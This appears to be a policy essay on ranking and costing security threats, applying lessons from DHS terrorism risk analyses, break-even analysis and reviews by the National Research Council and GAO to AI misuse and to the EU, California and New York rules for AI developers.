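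That was more careful than reporting a vulnerability index to four figures, but it did little to help the public set priorities. DHS classified most of the results, and the summary's main finding was that a wide range of threats pose a significant risk. The analysts also did not account for terrorists changing tactics when defences change.

An AI ranking that copied the rules for what counted as an event would omit some of the most common misuse. A cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion, while an armed assault needed only one death or injury. Every event also needed a clear beginning and end. A million frauds a year at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, but none would have counted as an event.

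### Twenty-six people and ten hazards

Someone still has to weigh the separate columns against each other. RAND researchers tested whether members of the public could do this for homeland security, using the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which other researchers had developed for environmental policy. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) uses public sources to describe the yearly risk that each of ten hazards poses to the whole United States. It describes every hazard by the same 17 attributes, including average deaths a year, the most deaths in one event, economic damage and how well scientists understand the hazard.

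In autumn 2012, 26 people took part in three workshops, one in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California. Each received $100 for five to six hours. They read a four-page summary of each of the ten hazards and ranked the hazards individually. Then they ranked the hazards' attributes by importance, and the researchers used those answers to calculate a second hazard ranking for each person. Participants considered why their two rankings differed, agreed on a ranking as a group, and finally made a private ranking in which they could disagree with the group.

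| Hazard | Average final ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Oil spill | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
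| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Participants agreed more by the end of the day. The average correlation between two people's rankings, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in the second and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. The rise in the second group could be due to chance. Group pressure may explain part of the increase, since people's final rankings were closer to their group's ranking than to their own first rankings. But participants said that different opinions were welcome in the discussions, and on average they favoured letting DHS use the results.

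The panelists disagreed most about the nuclear explosion. They argued mainly about whether terrorists would ever succeed in causing one, which a longer discussion of values would not have settled. A panel would probably disagree in the same way about an AI-assisted biological attack.

The 26 volunteers, mostly recruited through online advertisements, don't represent the country, and their ranking depended on the summaries. They cared most about deaths and severe injuries, and cyberattack had the fewest expected deaths of the ten in the summaries. The method still seems better than just asking people. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) found that it produced more informed rankings, with less evidence of bias, than a nationally representative survey. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) reports that DHS has also used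 an extended version on cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species.

### The harm done by influence operations

Analysts can count the deaths in an epidemic and the money lost to fraud, and almost everyone agrees that both are bad. For an influence campaign, they can count mostly posts, accounts and views, which measure effort and reach.

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million voters and persuades one in a thousand to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 10,000 switches move the margin by 20,000 votes. The campaign changes the result only if the candidate it opposes would otherwise have won by fewer than 20,000 votes. If the chance of such a close race is 0.5%, then on average only one such campaign in 200 changes who governs.

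Even then, people will disagree about the harm. Voters who prefer the new winner may see no loss in the result, so an analyst who puts a dollar value on it is taking a political side. A more neutral measure is harm to the process, which could include how many people voted on the basis of a deception or how far trust in the fairness of elections fell. But both are hard to attribute to one campaign. A campaign that persuades nobody may still do damage if news of it makes people doubt an honest result.

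The 2011 national assessment shows how easily a risk analysis can miss this kind of harm. Experts advised the Department of Homeland Security to be cautious with its measure of psychological distress. The later draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* explains that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, analysts calculated distress from the numbers of deaths, injuries and illnesses. An influence campaign that injured nobody would have scored zero for distress by that method. RAND's workshops would also have measured this harm poorly, because none of the 17 attributes covered deception or trust in elections.

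Influence operations can also make other threats worse. If false health advice during an epidemic leads to more deaths, an analyst could count those additional deaths under biological threats or influence operations, but should not count them under both.

For now, it seems better to report influence operations in a separate column, with a description of what a bad outcome would involve, than to invent a dollar figure for their harm. Officials can still decide whether to fund protection by comparing its cost with what they would pay to avoid that outcome.

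### The largest threat and the next dollar

Suppose the expected losses are those in the earlier table, and one countermeasure is available for each threat. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Threat | Expected loss | Cost of measure | Cut in loss | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worms | 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 2 | 4 |
| Fraud | 3 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.6 | 6 |

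Biology is the largest threat and fraud the smallest, but the order reverses when the measures against them are ranked by benefit per dollar. The biological measure costs twice as much as it saves, though a cheaper one might rank first.

Officials should rank measures by benefit per dollar if they can buy any amount of each. If they have exactly $0.5 billion and must buy each measure whole or not at all, they should choose the worm measure, which saves $2 billion, over the fraud measure, which saves $0.6 billion.

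A limit on catastrophic loss can put biology first again. In the example, the yearly chance of a $2 trillion epidemic is 0.5%. Suppose the government requires the yearly chance of any loss above $1 trillion to be no more than 0.4%. Suppose also that each extra $1 billion a year spent on biodefence lowers the chance of the epidemic by 5% of its original value. Meeting the limit takes a 20% cut, so the first $4 billion a year has to go to biology. Fraud and worms can't cause a loss that large in this example, so spending on them doesn't help meet the limit.

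The $4 billion needed to meet the limit prevents only $2 billion of expected loss. If that $4 billion is the government's whole budget, it also gives up $2.6 billion in savings from the other two measures, which would have cost $0.6 billion. A limit of 0.5% would have required no spending on biology. Officials could instead give catastrophic losses extra weight, but a dollar lost in an epidemic would have to count more than 12 times as much as an ordinary dollar before the biological measure ranked above the fraud measure.

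Mueller and Stewart argue that public officials should be roughly risk-neutral, treating a small chance of a huge loss like a certain loss with the same expected value. On that view, the limit wastes $2 billion a year. The best reason for the limit is that the dollar estimate may leave out part of the harm, such as the collapse of a government or damage that takes generations to repair. If so, officials should say what they think is missing, because otherwise a limit could justify almost any expense.

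### Break-even analysis

These calculations need a probability for the catastrophe, which is usually the least reliable number. **Break-even analysis** starts from the cost of a measure and works out how likely the event would have to be for the measure to pay:

Break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss from the event × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $500 billion event by 20%. The break-even probability is 1 ÷ (500 × 0.2), or 1% a year. Experts who disagree about whether the annual chance is 2% or 10% can still agree to buy the measure, because both estimates are above 1%.

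Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this to the rise in US spending after September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra money removed 45% of the risk, which they considered generous. It would then pay only if, without it, the country would have suffered one of the following:

| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
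|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion, like September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear explosion in New York | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the increase in spending was not worth its cost, and that the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere. Their later paper is more favorable to the FBI, which was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. Assuming that work removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself if an attack like that of September 2001 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They accept that some readers might find that plausible.

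Critics can no longer attack the probability, but they can still attack the other assumptions. The share of risk removed is especially hard to know. If the $1 billion measure removes 2% of the risk instead of 20%, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. The size of the loss matters just as much. *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?* (von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan, 2006) found that protecting airliners could be worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above about 40% in ten years, the economic loss was above about $75 billion, and the equipment cost less than about $15 billion. It also found that the loss could reach $250 billion. With a 40% chance of attack, a $15 billion system would have to remove half the expected loss to break even if an attack caused $75 billion in losses, but only 15% if it caused $250 billion.

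Officials also need some evidence about whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. Mueller and Stewart use insurance prices. In 2009 the median yearly premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which suggests that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below 1 in 30,000. But the government had promised to share the insurers' losses, so the premium may understate the risk. The market for insurance against AI-assisted epidemics is too small to provide a similar check.

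Analysts can also solve the same formula for the loss instead of the probability, which makes it useful for influence operations. Suppose a campaign has a 0.5% chance of changing an election result, and a $20 million programme would cut that to 0.4%. The programme breaks even if preventing a changed result is worth $20 billion. Officials only have to judge whether it is worth at least that much, without naming an exact value.

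### Tails, displacement and shared benefits

A common objection to break-even analysis is that one extreme event can outweigh everything else. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear a nuclear attack should pay for measures against nuclear attack, not for tens of billions of dollars of general protection. This answer also works for AI. Someone whose main fear is an AI-assisted epidemic has a reason to pay for checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but not for every measure that a company labels AI security.

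Their use of the historical record is less convincing. They report that Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the 12 years after September 2001. But suppose the FBI's work is just worth its budget, so that an attack on the scale of 2001 would happen once in 60 years without it and once in 600 years with it. Twelve years without such an attack would then be 98% likely. That is also the probability if the FBI's work achieved nothing and such attacks would happen only once in 600 years anyway, so the absence of an attack can't distinguish between the two cases.

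Displacement lowers the benefit of a measure and can change how measures rank. If half the fraud that the $0.1 billion measure prevents moves elsewhere and does the same harm, the measure's benefit per dollar falls from 6 to 3, below the 4 for the measure against worms. Mueller and Stewart doubt that security measures deter dedicated terrorists, because they could easily find other targets. They therefore prefer measures that work against many kinds of attack. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but the scanners address only specific threats to aircraft, while the FBI can reassign its staff as threats change.

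Some measures also help with problems that aren't on the list. Partly for this reason, the National Research Council was more optimistic about comparing countermeasures than about comparing threats. It noted that the same laboratories, trained doctors and disease detectives help in both biological attacks and natural outbreaks. Between 2001 and 2006, US health departments doubled the number of epidemiologists and similar staff they hired with preparedness grants. The health department wanted to group the outcomes of attacks by the care patients would need, such as help with breathing, so that it could prepare for several agents at once, but DHS had given it only finished results, which it couldn't regroup.

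Counting shared benefits can make the biological measure in the example worth its cost. Suppose the same $1 billion also cuts the cost of natural epidemics, which averages $50 billion a year, by 2%. That adds $1 billion to the original $0.5 billion benefit, so the measure returns $1.50 per dollar instead of the 50 cents it returns from its effect on AI misuse alone.

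## How a threat ranking can be tested

As with the forecasts in Lugar's survey, years without an attack are weak evidence about how likely a rare attack is. Suppose analysts put the chance of a certain biological attack at 2% a year and a critic puts it at 0.2%. Ten years without an attack would be 82% likely under the first estimate and 98% likely under the second, so they would favour the critic's estimate by only 1.2 to 1. It would take about 150 years without an attack to reject the 2% estimate at the usual 5% significance level.

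An attack would be stronger evidence. The chance of at least one in ten years is 18% on the analysts' estimate and 2% on the critic's, so an attack in that time would favour the analysts' estimate by about nine to one. But officials have to spend money before that evidence arrives, so analysts need other ways to test a ranking.

### Four tests that don't need an attack

The easiest test is **verification**, which means checking that the software does the calculations its designers intended. One way is to enter extreme values for which the right answer is obvious, which would have immediately exposed the BTRA's faulty formula for repeated attacks. Verification covers only the calculations, so a model that passes can still be wrong about the world.

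**Validation** compares a model's results with what actually happens. Analysts can't validate a whole model of bioterrorism, but they can validate some of its parts. According to the National Research Council, DHS missed easy opportunities to validate its models. Its infrastructure modellers forecast the economic damage from Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in 2008, but never compared the forecast with the actual damage. They said the storm had taken a different path from the one in the model, and the Council's committee replied that they could have rerun the model with the real path. The same modellers projected the effects of an influenza outbreak, but nobody checked the results against the many seasonal outbreaks on record.

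Testing the other parts helps less when the part nobody can test is the most uncertain. Suppose an estimate of T could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, and estimates of V and C by a factor of 3 each. If the errors are unrelated, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 16. Trials that measured V perfectly would reduce that factor only to about 13.

Analysts sometimes test a model by asking experts whether its results look odd. The National Academies' *The Path Forward*, a chapter of the Council's 2010 review, calls this test inadequate. If the same experts supplied the model's probabilities, they will probably find its results plausible even if those results are wrong.

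A third test is to score forecasts. The Council wanted DHS to record what its experts assumed about terrorists' intentions and abilities, note any dissent, and track how often the assumptions proved correct. DHS used whichever terrorism experts other agencies could spare, which must have made it hard to track any one expert's accuracy. A team working on AI misuse could forecast how many accounts a company will close for attempted fraud next quarter, or when a freely downloadable model will match a restricted one. Accurate forecasts of this kind would show that the team understands parts of the problem, but they would be only weak evidence that its estimate of a rare catastrophe is right.

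The last test, **sensitivity analysis**, changes the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. The table applies it to the invented annual losses, in billions of dollars, used earlier to compare biology, worms and fraud.

| Assumption | Biology | Worms | Fraud | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10 | 5 | 3 | Biology, worms, fraud |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.1%, not 0.5% | 2 | 5 | 3 | Worms, fraud, biology |
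| A worm does $25 billion of damage, not $50 billion | 10 | 2.5 | 3 | Biology, fraud, worms |
| Fraud costs 50% more | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | Biology, worms, fraud |
| Every loss is half as large | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Biology, worms, fraud |

Biological misuse no longer ranks first if the yearly chance of an epidemic is below 0.25%, so the top of this ranking depends on a number that nobody can measure. A 50% error in the fraud figure, which analysts could probably detect, would not change the order, and neither would an error that affects every threat equally. If analysts have overestimated AI's usefulness to all attackers, for example, they should lower all the estimates together, because varying each one separately would make the ranking look more fragile than it is.

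Sensitivity analysis needs no new data, and the committee treated it as the minimum DHS should do if it couldn't validate a model. But a ranking can stay the same under every change the analysts try and still be wrong because every version of the model omits a factor such as displacement.

None of the four tests can determine how much each kind of harm matters. Suppose three officials agree on all the facts but have different priorities. From most to least important, the first ranks the threats biology, cyberattack, fraud; the second, cyberattack, fraud, biology; and the third, fraud, biology, cyberattack. By two votes to one, they put biology above cyberattack, cyberattack above fraud, and fraud above biology, so these votes don't produce a consistent ranking. The National Academies cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about such problems and conclude that even reliable methods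 would not generally produce a single ranking of terrorist threats, because how much weight to give each harm is a political question.

### The "low confidence" verdict

DHS's 2009 infrastructure plan set a reasonable standard, calling for risk assessments to be documented, reproducible, defensible and complete. Outsiders should be able to read how analysts reached a result and get the same result from the same data. Analysts should be able to justify their method, and their assessments should cover threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council found in 2010 that DHS had mostly not met these criteria.

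The committee examined six models and methods. It received no documents on the risk calculations behind the grants, only an offer to put it in touch with someone who could answer questions. TRAM, the scoring tool that the Port Authority used, had never been peer reviewed. The committee knew of no validation study for any of the department's terrorism models. Earlier reviewers of the BTRA had to meet with the developers to work out what its software did.

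Some of the models, including the BTRA and the TSA's aviation model, were proprietary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also sometimes uses proprietary models, but its guidance calls for public documentation and, where feasible, enough access to the inputs and outputs for outsiders to replicate the results. The same rule would be useful for AI companies, since much of the evidence about their models comes from tests they own.

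*The Path Forward* concluded that, until DHS corrected its faults, "only low confidence should be placed in most of the risk analyses" it conducted. The committee's main complaint was that the rankings' validity and reliability were untested, so officials couldn't tell which ones to trust, even if most were right.

A DHS spokesman said the department had addressed many of the issues in the two years since the review began, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Science panel has “low confidence” in Homeland Security’s risk analyses* (2010). The committee had already heard a similar claim about the BTRA and judged the changes too small. Cox, who had worked on the 2008 BTRA review, doubted that DHS could easily change its approach, because it had built its reporting formats, grant rules and budget decisions around threat, vulnerability and consequence.

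The committee trusted the department's natural hazard models far more. FEMA's software for estimating losses from earthquakes, floods and hurricanes is free, so anyone can try it. Researchers often compare the predictions of such models with what happened and have documented the models' main limitations.

These models deserve more trust mainly because their users know roughly how wrong they can be, not because the models are especially precise. Mature risk assessments are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. Some parts of the models are hard to validate even with a century of records, because only about 20 US river floods since 1900 have involved ten or more deaths.

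### Secrecy and outside review

The committee thought that security concerns were apparently not the reason the documents were missing. It also pointed out that an agency can benefit from documentation and peer review without publishing its model in the open literature.

Publishing a threat ranking lets more people look for mistakes, but it may also show attackers which attacks the defenders haven't thought of. The same conflict applies to the ratings AI companies publish.

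An agency can often publish its method while keeping its data secret. The committee wanted the documentation for each model to include simple worked examples, which could use invented numbers. A mathematician can see that the BTRA's formula for repeated attacks was wrong without any classified information. But publishing the method doesn't help outsiders judge the inputs, which are often the weakest part of a terrorism model.

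Reviewers with security clearances can partly solve this problem. The committee couldn't fully examine how DHS turned its experts' questions into requests for intelligence, and it recommended that a group of cleared outside experts review how DHS gathers and checks its intelligence data. These reviewers can see the real numbers and ask where they came from, but everyone without access has to trust their conclusions. Few people have both a clearance and the right statistical training, and those who do may share the assumptions of the agencies they used to work for.

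Reviewers can make a threat ranking easier to test by publishing their criticisms of the method, as the 2008 committee did for a classified assessment. DHS was then able to dispute those criticisms in public, and readers could judge some of the arguments for themselves.

### Seventeen AI assessments and one estimate of likelihood

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors such as water, energy and banking to assess AI risks to those sectors within 90 days. The assessments covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked each one for six elements.

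| What GAO looked for | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A description of the method | 15 |
| The uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| The possible risks, including how likely they were | 0 |
| The level of risk, combining likelihood and harm | 0 |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| A link between each remedy and the risks it addresses | 0 |

Only one of the 17 gave any likelihood. Almost all recommended remedies, but an official with a limited budget couldn't have used them to decide which remedy to pay for first.

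The agencies blamed the deadline and a lack of data about a quickly changing technology. Another, simpler cause was that most of them had followed a DHS template that didn't include likelihood or the level of risk. In August 2024, DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a better template that suggested percentages or rankings but still didn't fully cover likelihood.

GAO's review tested only for completeness, so an agency could have passed it by inventing a probability for every risk. But a missing probability is easier to notice than a bad one, and an estimate has to exist before anyone can test it.

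DHS agreed to fix the guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required the assessments. In March, a new order began a review of preparedness policy, which paused related work on infrastructure. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. As of February 2026, DHS expected to complete the work by 31 March 2027.

CISA has meanwhile reduced its other work on risk by dropping six free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reports that concerns about workload prompted the cut, which could leave organisations knowing less about their own weaknesses. Two months later, the agency's acting chief told senior staff to consider a new set of priorities, including risk assessments, in every decision (Geller (2026),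 *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

### What AI developers have to estimate

The most detailed rules for developers are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

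The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each serious risk, but they don't have to use numbers. A company may call a risk "moderate", or describe its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". One company might use "unlikely" for a 20% chance and another for 0.1%, and hardly any outcome could prove either wrong.

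The code requires some modelling of attackers. Companies have to write scenarios of how harm could occur, and their testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the attackers in those scenarios. The code's list of factors that may create risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious users, which together are close to T. Companies also have to consider whether people could get round their safeguards, but they don't have to estimate how many blocked users would move to a rival's model or try a different attack.

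The code also doesn't require companies to compare types of misuse. It lists four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Everyday fraud isn't on the list. Companies decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, but they don't have to say which risk is largest.

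Some of the code's less prominent requirements would make companies' judgements easier to test. A company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Outsiders could score those forecasts within a few years if companies published them. A company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold. Its safety margins must allow for possible errors in its assessment, and the code mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as one factor to consider.

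The code applies its strictest scientific standards to model tests, which must be reproducible and give a reasonable indication of how a model behaves outside the test. It sets no equally specific standard for the final risk estimate, so a company could combine an excellent laboratory trial with a poor guess about how many people would attempt an attack. Data on actual misuse would help correct such guesses. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed with companies how information on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

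California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a report before releasing a new model. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

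The law doesn't require numerical probabilities, a model of attackers' choices or a ranking of misuses. It defines a catastrophe partly by whether a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It therefore leaves out small frauds, however many there are, as DHS's 2011 national assessment did. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited". That description is fair for risk estimation, although publication at least gives critics something to examine.

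New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also applies only to large developers and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. It doesn't require numerical probabilities or a comparison of misuses either.

The EU code has the strongest provisions for outside review. Companies that sign it must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators can't depend financially on the company. California's law requires developers to report on outside evaluations but not to commission any.

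Under the code, companies give the AI Office their full reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office can therefore do much the same job as a cleared reviewer, if it has enough qualified staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the leading companies. DHS had a similar shortage in 2010, and relied so heavily on contractors that the National Academies committee wasn't sure the department's leaders always understood the assumptions behind the models they had paid for.
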